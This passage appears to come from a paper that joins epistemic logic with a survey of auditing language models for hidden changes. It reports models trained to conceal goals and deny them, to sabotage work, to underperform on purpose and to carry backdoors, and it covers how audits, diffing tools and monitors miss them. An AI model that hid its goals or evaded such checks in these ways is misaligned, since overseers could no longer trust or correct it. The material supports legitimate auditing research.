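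In pattern 3, the goal "the auditor believes c" is achievable without changing any facts, but only by leaving the auditor with no arrows, and therefore with inconsistent beliefs. To exclude this solution, the goal must also require the auditor's beliefs to be consistent. Schlögl and colleagues note that most synthesis methods do not address whether beliefs stay consistent, and they propose one that does for private messages.

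The theorem also does not show that event models can express every kind of update. It matches one event to one pair of states, whereas a single procedure may have to work from many starting states. *Comparing the Update Expressivity of Communication Patterns and Action Models* (Castañeda, Rosenblueth and colleagues, 2023) studies communication patterns, which specify who receives messages from whom, with each receiver learning everything the sender knows. It proves that for some of these patterns, no event model has the same effect in all starting states. If the agent and the auditor agree to pool all they know, there is an event model for each starting state, but there may be no single event model that works for all of them.

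### What it costs to compute the answer

Checking whether a statement about knowledge is true in a given model takes time polynomial in the size of the input. Checking whether it will be true after a given series of events is harder. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for events that change no facts. Polynomial memory is enough to solve it, but it is PSPACE-hard, as is the problem de Haan and van de Pol studied, which uses series of semi-private announcements.

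The algorithm saves memory by not building the final model. To test whether the auditor believes a statement after ten weekends, it follows the auditor's arrows to pick one world and ten events, one for each weekend, and checks the events' preconditions. It then tests the statement at that combination and moves on to the next. There may be more than a thousand combinations, but it stores only one at a time.

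Planning is harder still because the events must come from a fixed list. An epistemic planning problem consists of a starting state, a finite list of available events and a goal, and the task is to determine whether some sequence of those events reaches the goal. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), the general problem is undecidable even with two agents and no changes of fact, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This is consistent with the theorem that one event can reach almost any state, because the theorem lets us invent the event.

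The difficulty of planning depends heavily on how complicated the preconditions are. If they mention only plain facts and the events change no facts, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and for certain types of event, such as public and private announcements, it is NP-complete. Achilleos (2026) settles a previously open case in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proving that with two or more agents, planning is undecidable even if no event changes any facts and no precondition contains one "knows" inside another.

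The proof encodes a puzzle known to be undecidable. The puzzle has several kinds of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, and the task is to decide whether some row of blocks, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top and the bottom. In the first stage of a plan, each event adds a block by lengthening two paths of worlds, one for the top and one for the bottom. In the second stage, events delete matching symbols from the ends of both paths. The plan reaches its goal only if both paths disappear, so an algorithm for planning would also solve the puzzle.

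All the events in the seven patterns have the precondition ⊤ and set facts to fixed values. Achilleos lists planning with such events as decidable. If the company modifies the assistant only when it knows that nobody is watching, or the auditor runs a test only when it does not already know the answer, their events have preconditions about knowledge, and planning is no longer guaranteed to be decidable. An auditor can still find out what the company could achieve within ten weekends, because a finite list of events gives only finitely many sequences of ten, and a computer can check each one.

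## What auditors find when they look for a hidden goal

Event models include an assumption about whether the auditor can tell the modifying event e from the null event n. With a real language model, this depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine and how well it can use what it finds. Researchers have studied both by planting a goal or habit in a language model and asking people or other models to find it.

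### Four teams and 52 habits

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran. The hidden objective concerned reward models, which developers use in training to imitate how human judges would score a chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

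The model went on to exploit the other five. The only link between the 52 habits is the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, so the researchers also trained it not to.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open investigation, they were told one of the model's 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded. The fourth was the only one without access to a sample of the training data.

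The successful teams found the few documents about reward models, and could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. On the best team, one researcher found them in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text about AI models with worrying behaviour worked equally well. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may contain no such documents. A company that hides a change from its auditor would also be unlikely to hand over any that exist.

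Auditors who only talked to the model could tell that something was odd, but not why. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked, said vaguely that it added depth of flavour. An auditor who asks why the shopping assistant favours the company's kettles may get an equally harmless-sounding explanation.

Some indirect methods of questioning worked better. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples. When they had it continue a third-person text about the assistant, it did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave the same objective to a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to resist questioning, both methods failed almost completely.

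### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Trenton Bricken and colleagues made such tests repeatable in 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, extended this approach to a larger and more varied set of 56 models. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two planting methods and two concealment methods. They planted the behaviour by training the model on either conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then taught the model to conceal the behaviour, either with examples of discreet answers or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

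The investigator can chat with the model and change its instructions before submitting up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model, which is given the right answer, counts the investigation as a success if any guess captures that behaviour. Each figure averages 16 investigations per model.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. In this tool, a second model writes the beginnings of many different texts, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format. Another tool, which altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. The altered models' answers often included false admissions of faults, which the investigator then pursued.

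The training method made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% of investigations of models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that fine-tuned its assistant on sample shopping conversations and then trained it to deny any bias would probably produce a model that is similarly hard to investigate.

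The investigator's success also depended on which behaviour was hidden. It reliably found self-promotion through ordinary conversation, because the behaviour appears in everyday answers. It rarely found a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. One tool made this model write messages as if it were the user, and the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the habit in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. If the shopping assistant favoured the company's kettles only for customers in one town, its auditor would need a similar clue.

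Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the researchers trained them not to, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger concealment training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. Asking the model is therefore an easy test that can work if nobody has trained it to hide its goal, but a denial is weak evidence if the developer might have.

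Newer tools have improved on the original results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better way of steering models towards honesty gave success rates of about 83% to 91% on models trained on documents. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that training models to describe their own learned behaviours gave better results on the benchmark than any earlier method. The 58.0% therefore describes one investigator using one set of tools, not a limit on what auditors can find.

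### Overlooking the evidence

In some failed investigations, the investigator had the evidence but did not recognise it. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The investigator received summaries that described exactly this, but mistook it for flattery. The investigator also never used a tool for continuing raw text in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

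The same thing happened in an audit of models that made no attempt to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

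The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

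Treutlein and colleagues expect saboteurs to be much harder to catch if they make only small errors that look like honest mistakes, or if they behave well whenever they notice a test. Results from another game, reported in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), support the first expectation. Auditors had to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tasks. Two of the models were, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

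### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has kept an earlier version of the assistant can compare it with the new one instead of searching the new one for anything strange. Kocher and colleagues run both versions on ordinary web text. At each point, they compare how highly the two versions score each possible next word, then list the words that the newer version most often scores higher than the older one does.

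They tried this on the replicated model with the 52 habits. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the invented errors. The list pointed to at least a third of the 52 habits, although the model had been trained to conceal them and the web text was unrelated to them. For the shopping assistant, a list full of the company's brand names would give the auditor a good reason to investigate further.

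Comparing weights can reveal more. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on backdoored models. The best one, which compares weights, listed a word that named the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it in the list. None of the methods resisted every attempt to evade it.

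They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were not detections. Without such controls, an auditor can mistake the traces of harmless fine-tuning for a backdoor.

A comparison can also find real differences and miss the important one. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), one model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both of the tested methods correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. In our notation, such a comparison can establish c (that someone modified the model) without establishing g (what its new goal is). The auditor is then in pattern 6, where everyone sees an update but only the developer knows what it did.

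The models that are hardest to audit by conversation are also hard to audit by comparing them with the unmodified model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large improvements on AuditBench models trained on documents, but its method of comparing weights did little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it tested, with the unmodified model as a control, but it had first screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

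### What the auditors were told

Sheshadri and colleagues told their investigator that they had planted a behaviour, and kept reminding it. It therefore knew c from the start and had to find out which modification they had made, which is pattern 6 again. The four teams in Marks and colleagues' game also knew that something was wrong with their model, and later received an example. The researcher who sorted saboteurs from harmless models was closer to pattern 2, because each model might or might not have been modified.

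None of these auditors was in pattern 3, where the auditor is sure that nothing has happened. An auditor in pattern 3 may never run the tests, and may explain away an odd result, as it did with the rise in kettle sales. So we can infer little from the success rates about how often auditors would find a change they didn't suspect.

The closest example of an unsuspected change in these studies was an accident. In the data for AuditBench's stronger concealment training, about 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. As a result, some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the investigator's transcripts when they searched them for behaviours they had not planted. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

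Here the developers did not know what they had changed. Thousands of transcripts contained the evidence, but the investigator was looking for a planted behaviour and had been instructed not to give formatting errors as answers. Somebody found the fault through a separate search for unplanned changes.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the company has modified the assistant. The audit detects 58% of modifications and never raises a false alarm, and this time it finds nothing. Out of 1,000 assistants in this situation, 100 have been modified and the audit misses 42 of them. It also passes all 900 unmodified ones. The chance that an assistant has been modified after a clean audit is therefore:

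42 / (42 + 900) ≈ 4.5%

The audit has cut the probability by more than half, but the auditor still has an arrow to the world where c is true.

Several of the assumptions favor the auditor. The 58% comes from an investigator that knew there was something to find and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor would have nobody to tell them which guess was right. The 58% is also an average over easy and hard models. At the 22.2% rate for the hardest group, the audit would miss about 78 of the 100 modified assistants, and the chance that an assistant with a clean audit had been modified would be about 8%.

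AuditBench's main test included no unmodified models, so it doesn't support the assumption of no false alarms. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of unmodified assistants, the chance that an assistant had been modified despite a clean audit would rise only to 5.5%. But the audit would flag 180 unmodified assistants along with 58 modified ones, so only about 24% of alarms would be correct, rather than all of them.

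A second audit helps only if it can catch changes the first one missed. If each audit had an independent 58% chance of success, two clean audits would reduce the probability of a hidden change to about 1.9%. If the audit always finds some kinds of change and always misses others, a second clean result adds nothing and the probability stays at 4.5%. AuditBench suggests that real audits are somewhere in between. With chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations of one model.

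The calculation also requires a starting probability above zero. The auditor in pattern 3 assigns c a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any detection rate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might raise the detection rate, but mathematics limits how well some changes can be detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get the decision they want on any application by making a tiny change to it.

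They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Efficient means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They prove two main results:

- If the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, every training procedure allows an undetectable backdoor. The tester cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
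- If the tester also has the weights and the training data, undetectable backdoors still exist for two particular ways of training small networks. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices on which newer encryption methods rely.

Most cryptographers accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The results also concern classifiers, not chatbots, and the one about full access covers only networks with a single hidden layer. In practice, developers usually go on to adjust all of a network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors in the second result would survive this.

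The definition also excludes the change in our running example. An undetectable backdoor must leave behaviour on ordinary inputs practically unchanged, so it cannot make an assistant recommend the company's kettles to ordinary customers. The definition could cover an assistant that behaves fairly until someone with the key sends it a particular kind of message.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that for some deep networks, no algorithm can reliably tell backdoored models from honest ones, even with unlimited computing power. They also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoors: people without the key can efficiently do better than people who have it.

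Other results are more hopeful for the defender. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that an auditor can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the task the model is meant to perform. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It finds that, for defenders with limited computing power, defence is easier than learning the function from examples, but impossible if the set of possible functions is rich enough for their workings to be hidden.

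How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. If training on these examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. But the defender needs those examples, and the result shows only that the rule can be reconstructed, not that a defender can detect whether a backdoor exists. It also does not cover a developer who can change the weights directly, as the company in our example can.

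### Having the information and using it

The idealised parties in event models know every logical consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The theorems about backdoors show that an auditor can fall far short of this.

Suppose the auditor has a complete copy of a model with a backdoor of the 2022 kind. The copy may contain enough information to tell e from n. If it does, an event model has no arrow from e to n for the auditor, and the auditor knows c. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the auditor has no efficient way to find out that c is true. The auditor knows c only in the sense that it follows from information the auditor has, as the best opening move in chess follows from the rules.

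With the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, the weights do not determine the answer to the auditor's question. Their backdoor gives the developer pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The auditor's question is therefore mainly whether the developer knows such a pair. An epistemic model needs two worlds to represent this, with the same weights but a difference in what the developer knows, like the worlds v1 and v2 that differed only in what the auditor had found out.

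It is safer to draw a real auditor's arrows according to what its tests can tell apart. If none of them distinguishes e from n, the auditor keeps an arrow between the two, even if it has the weights. The investigator that read an accurate summary and drew the wrong conclusion keeps the arrow too. This corrects the model only for the question of what happened, since the auditor is still assumed to reason perfectly about everything else.

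If the arrows depend on the available tests, the auditor can also learn something from an old file, because a new test is an event that can have one result if c is true and another if it is false. A logically omniscient auditor could never learn anything by analysing a file again. An auditor who cannot find a change today has a reason to keep a copy of the model, because a better method may find it later. Finding a backdoor of the 2022 kind would take a break in the cryptography or far more computing power. For one of the 2026 kind, no analysis of the weights alone would be reliable, so the auditor would need evidence about what the developer did or knows.

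## What a modified model can tell about its own modification

An auditor who cannot find a change by examining the assistant may hope that the assistant itself has noticed. Five of the seven patterns assume that it has not, and all five are impossible if an agent always knows its own goals. Whether fine-tuning can be hidden from the model it changes is partly a matter for experiment, and it helps to ask about three things that the assistant might know on Monday:

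- It favours the company's products (K_a g).
- Somebody modified it (K_a c).
- The auditor does not know about the modification (K_a ¬K_u c), or the developer does, or any other fact about who knows.

Nearly all the experiments test what a modified model can tell about its present behaviour. A few come close to testing what it can tell about the change itself, and none seems to test whether it can tell who else knows about the change.

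### Describing a trained habit

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them, then asked the models about themselves. Some models always picked the riskier of two options. Others wrote insecure code, and one of these could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A third group played Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word without using the word itself.

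Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three set-ups with open-weight models:

| Trained behaviour | Model | A typical question | Answers that fitted the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | Gemma 2 9B | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 82% |
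| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | What word do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | The same | 68% |

These questions are about what the model does now. One of the other questions begins "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way" and asks the model to guess which way. A correct guess shows that the model can describe its behaviour, but the question already states that the model was fine-tuned.

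Such descriptions can arise through a fairly simple mechanism. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding one nearly constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushes it towards a general concept such as risk or caution. In a model trained to play safe, the words closest to this vector included "lowering" and "cautious", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The same vector changes both the model's choices and its answers about itself. If this is right, the model can correctly describe the result of its training without any record of having been trained.

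Models' self-descriptions can also change as training adds a behaviour and then removes it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made them harmful in unrelated conversations too. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Across 15 models, the self-ratings and the measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

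The models' ratings of themselves were less accurate after the repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their rating of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The smaller models in particular described themselves as better than they were. All the retrained models had also been modified twice, which asking about their present traits does not reveal. If the company restores the shopping assistant's old goal, the assistant can truthfully say that it treats all kettles fairly, although c is still true.

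Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on bad examples may simply learn to call themselves bad. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) documents a related problem with training a model to describe itself better. Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so its predictions have to be compared with what it does after the fine-tuning, not with the behaviour it was trained to predict.

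### Habits that models describe badly

Some models reliably follow a rule they cannot state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026), a model with eight billion parameters was trained to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of dishes. The share of dishes in which it left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, it named on average 0.16 of the five after training on examples and 0.07 after training by reward, down from 0.48 before training.

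The trained model had trouble listing the rule on request, but when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, it predicted its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient overall was 77.4% accurate. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking the shopping assistant which kettle it would recommend than by asking whether it is biased.

Agarwal also told the models that they had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. The original model, which had no such training, named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers. It seems to have taken the claim as true and guessed. So if an auditor tells an assistant that its goals have been changed, the assistant may describe a change that never happened.

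Backdoors are even harder for a model to report, because it misbehaves only when it sees the trigger. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks when the trigger was present and play safe otherwise, then tested whether they would report having a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, the model learned the backdoor almost perfectly but did worse than the original model on questions about it.

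Betley and colleagues' models could not name their triggers by default, according to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The usual explanation is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often cannot say what leads to B. Adding training examples that put the bad answer before the prompt that caused it helped larger models such as GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tried this on two smaller models. They scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of up to 200 guesses, with 1 for a perfect match. Both models scored 0 before the reversed examples were added, and they scored 0.02 and 0.042 afterward.

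The researchers then had the models guess triggers, tried each guess on ten forbidden requests, and rewarded the models for guesses that made them misbehave. Within a few training steps, the models suddenly began to name their triggers. This is useful to a defender but weak evidence that the models had known the triggers all along, since the procedure tests guesses until some work.

### Noticing a change

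A model that describes its habit may believe it has always had it. To find out whether a model knows c, researchers would have to ask modified and unmodified copies, without hints, whether anybody had changed them, and compare the answers. None of the studies above does this. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers temporarily alter a model's internal activity while it is running and ask whether it noticed.

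Without special training, most models do not detect alterations to their own computation. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open-weight models whether their computation had been altered, and none did better than chance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found that seven models reported between 0% and 8% of alterations. After fine-tuning for the task, the best of them reported 95.5% and raised no false alarms. However, alterations that pushed the trained models towards a wrong answer succeeded more often than they had before the fine-tuning.

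Positive results need careful controls. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic reported that Claude models sometimes detected concepts that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. Hahami and Sinha (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, showed that tampering makes small models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, even when the correct answer is no. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a test similar to Lindsey's on four open-weight models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported this as tampering too, so they seem to detect something unusual without being able to tell where it came from.

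A model may contain signs of a change that it does not mention. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the answers of 19 models while the models were still writing them. Each model assigned lower probability to the text after the swap, but almost none mentioned interference. Those that remarked on the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa's summary, *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signs of detection that the last layers of the network suppressed.

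Fine-tuning is probably harder for a model to notice than any of this, because a temporary alteration disturbs a model that is otherwise the same as before, whereas fine-tuning leaves no unaltered part that could detect the change. The best illustration is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents supporting a false claim, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then told the models, truthfully, that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and that they should answer from common sense. This reduced their belief in the false claims only slightly, except for some blatantly absurd ones. When another model argued against the claims, the trained models often tried to persuade it that they were true.

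These models had been told c and still could not work out which of their beliefs came from the change.

### Knowing and saying

A model that denies having a hidden goal may be unaware of the goal or concealing it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, ruled out ignorance by putting the hidden objective in the model's written instructions, along with an order to keep it secret. One objective was to book only American Airlines flights, although they were far more expensive. The model carried out such tasks and, when questioned, always denied having a secret objective.

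The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a school question, sometimes wrongly, and afterwards said honestly whether the answer had been true. None of the examples concerned secret objectives, but the fine-tuned model almost always admitted to having one when it did, and claimed to have one when it didn't at most 1% of the time. Its earlier denials were therefore not evidence that it was unaware of its objective. However, the model could read that objective in its prompt. It might not be able to describe a goal that exists only in its weights.

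Researchers have attached a small trained component, called an adapter, to make a model describe its habits. *Introspection Adapters* reports at least some correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, which had been trained not to confess. In two of these models, the adapter raised the rate of correct descriptions from 0% to 22% and 26%. Even very small adapters worked to some extent, which the researchers take as a sign that the models already contained the information and only needed help expressing it.

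The adapter describes behaviour more than it detects change. When the researchers built it on a model that already had the hidden habit, so that there was no change to detect, it still reported the habit 8% to 10% of the time. On the replicated model with 52 habits, it revealed 16 of them, but never the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

The original adapter also reports behaviours the model doesn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven models with hidden behaviours. When it failed to find the real behaviour, it described a wrong one more than 95% of the time. Their adapter found all seven and made roughly half as many false reports, but it has to be trained on the data used to modify the model, which a secretive company would not provide. A post on the forum LessWrong,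 *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, reports that misleading openings to an answer can make the original adapter misreport almost every time. The original adapter's reports are best treated as test results, with a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

### Who else knows

How the assistant would act on what it knows depends on its higher-order knowledge, meaning what it knows about what others know. If it knows about the change and thinks the auditor does too, it has no secret to keep, but if it thinks the auditor hasn't been told, as in pattern 5, it can either disclose the change or hide it. A brief literature search found no experiment in which researchers asked a modified model who else knew about its modification.

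The closest tests use stories. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes one, Hi-ToM, in which characters move objects while others are present or away. Its hardest questions extend the form "Where does A think B thinks the object is?" to four nested beliefs. Even Hi-ToM scores are hard to interpret. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) found that only 2.5% of the four-belief questions require all four levels of reasoning. In 85% of the four-belief questions, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location.

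The stories also state who was in the room, which example conversations about kettles do not. An assistant trained on those conversations would have little to reason from, even if it were very good at the puzzles.

### Why Friday's knowledge may not survive

Event models assume perfect recall, which *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* defines as follows: if an agent cannot tell two situations apart, it has gone through the same sequence of internal states in both. When all parties count the same steps, an axiom characterises it, which *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* gives in this form:

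K_a ○φ → ○K_a φ

The circle means "at the next step". If the agent knows now that φ will be true at the next step, then at the next step it will know that φ is true.

Suppose the company tells the assistant in a chat on Friday that it will certainly be retrained on Saturday. The assistant then knows ○c, and the axiom implies that it knows c after the retraining. But on Monday it starts a new conversation without Friday's chat, which was not in the training data either, so it no longer has any information about the change. Announcing a retraining in advance can make it common knowledge among people who remember the announcement, but not in a group that includes this assistant.

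*Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* proves that product update preserves perfect recall. Every new arrow requires an old one, so a possibility that the agent has excluded stays excluded. Fine-tuning does not necessarily preserve perfect recall. Before training, Agarwal's model correctly said for 93% of dishes that a professional chef would use at least one of the five forbidden ingredients. After training, it did so for 36%, or 14% when trained by reward, although nobody had intended to change what it knew about other cooks.

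The same could happen to the shopping assistant. Let b be the fact that the rival's kettle boils faster. The assistant knows b on Friday, and the modifying event does not affect b. The reduction axiom for belief then implies that the assistant still believes b on Monday. But a real assistant that spent the weekend training on praise for the company's kettle may have stopped believing b or come to believe the opposite.

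Memory loss also prevents the assistant from inferring c from g, because that inference requires knowing that g was false on Friday. If fine-tuning has replaced that knowledge along with the goal, the assistant may sincerely say that it prefers the company's kettles, that it always has, and that nobody changed it.

None of the seven patterns contains this state of mind, because in all of them c is true in every world where g is true. We can draw it by adding a world x to the two circles. At x, the assistant has had the goal since before Friday, so g is true and c is false, and every party has a loop. The agent's only arrow from w1 now leads to x instead of w0. One event can reach almost any state, so an event could produce this drawing, but it would have to change a fact about Friday.

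The new drawing changes what the auditor can learn by asking. In pattern 3, the agent has the same beliefs whether or not the company modified it, so the auditor can't tell from its sincere answers whether the company did. Here, a sincere assistant says that it favours the company's products at w1 and that it does not at w0. At both, it denies having been modified. An auditor who remembers that the assistant had no such goal on Friday can accept both the admission and the denial as sincere and conclude from the admission that c is true, a conclusion the assistant itself cannot draw. An auditor who assumed that the assistant had perfect recall would instead take the two answers together as proof of a lie.

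## What happens to beliefs when an unnoticed change is disclosed

Suppose on Wednesday the company truthfully tells the agent and the auditor that it modified the assistant over the weekend. All three are on the same call, so everyone hears the notice and knows that the others hear it. If the agent and the auditor suspected a modification, the notice confirms it. If they suspected nothing, product update gives an absurd result, and logicians have proposed several ways to avoid it.

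### The same notice, with and without suspicion

The event model for the notice has a single event t, which has precondition c and changes no facts. Each party has a loop at t. Product update then removes every world where c is false. Van Benthem and colleagues write that Stalnaker, Heim and others stated this view of announcements explicitly in the 1970s.

In pattern 2, the notice removes w0, where nothing happened, and leaves only (w1, t), with a loop for every party. Both c and g are true there, so both are now common knowledge.

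In pattern 3, (w1, t) is again the only new world, and the developer again has a loop there. But the agent's and the auditor's only arrows from w1 led to w0, which is gone, so they have no arrows left. By the rule for belief, they now believe every statement. The auditor, for example, believes both that the company modified the assistant and that it did not.

The reduction axiom gives the same answer. The auditor believes φ after the notice if and only if it believed on Monday that, if t could happen, φ would be true after t. The condition holds for every φ because t could not happen at the only world the auditor considered possible.

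In the running example, only the auditor was suspicious. After the notice, the auditor and the developer have common knowledge that c is true and that the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. No later event can repair those beliefs, so the public event k from the discussion of reachable states would have to come before the notice.

This is a defect of the method, not a prediction about auditors. People often learn that something they believed is false. In an example from *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026), Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob, whom she trusts, tells her that it was open. Alice changes her mind about the door, but under product update she would come to believe everything.

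### News about what someone knows

The contradiction can also be about what someone else knows. Smets uses an example to show where standard dynamic epistemic logic fails. Someone secretly looks at a hidden coin, sees heads, and later privately tells a friend, "I know that it's heads." The friend had considered heads possible, but she was sure that he had not looked. His statement is false in every world she considered possible, so the update leaves her with none.

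The developer has the same problem in pattern 7, where the auditor has found the modification but the developer thinks the auditor has not. Suppose the auditor now tells the developer, "I know that you modified the assistant." The developer has known about the modification from the start, but it was wrong about the auditor. Its only arrow leads to a world where the auditor suspects nothing. The auditor's statement is false in that world, so the developer ends up believing everything.

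### Ranking worlds instead of excluding them

People usually believe they are awake because they find it much more plausible than dreaming, even though they have not ruled dreaming out. *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) builds a logic on this idea. In a plausibility model, each party ranks the worlds it cannot tell apart. It knows what is true at all of these worlds and believes what is true at the most plausible ones.

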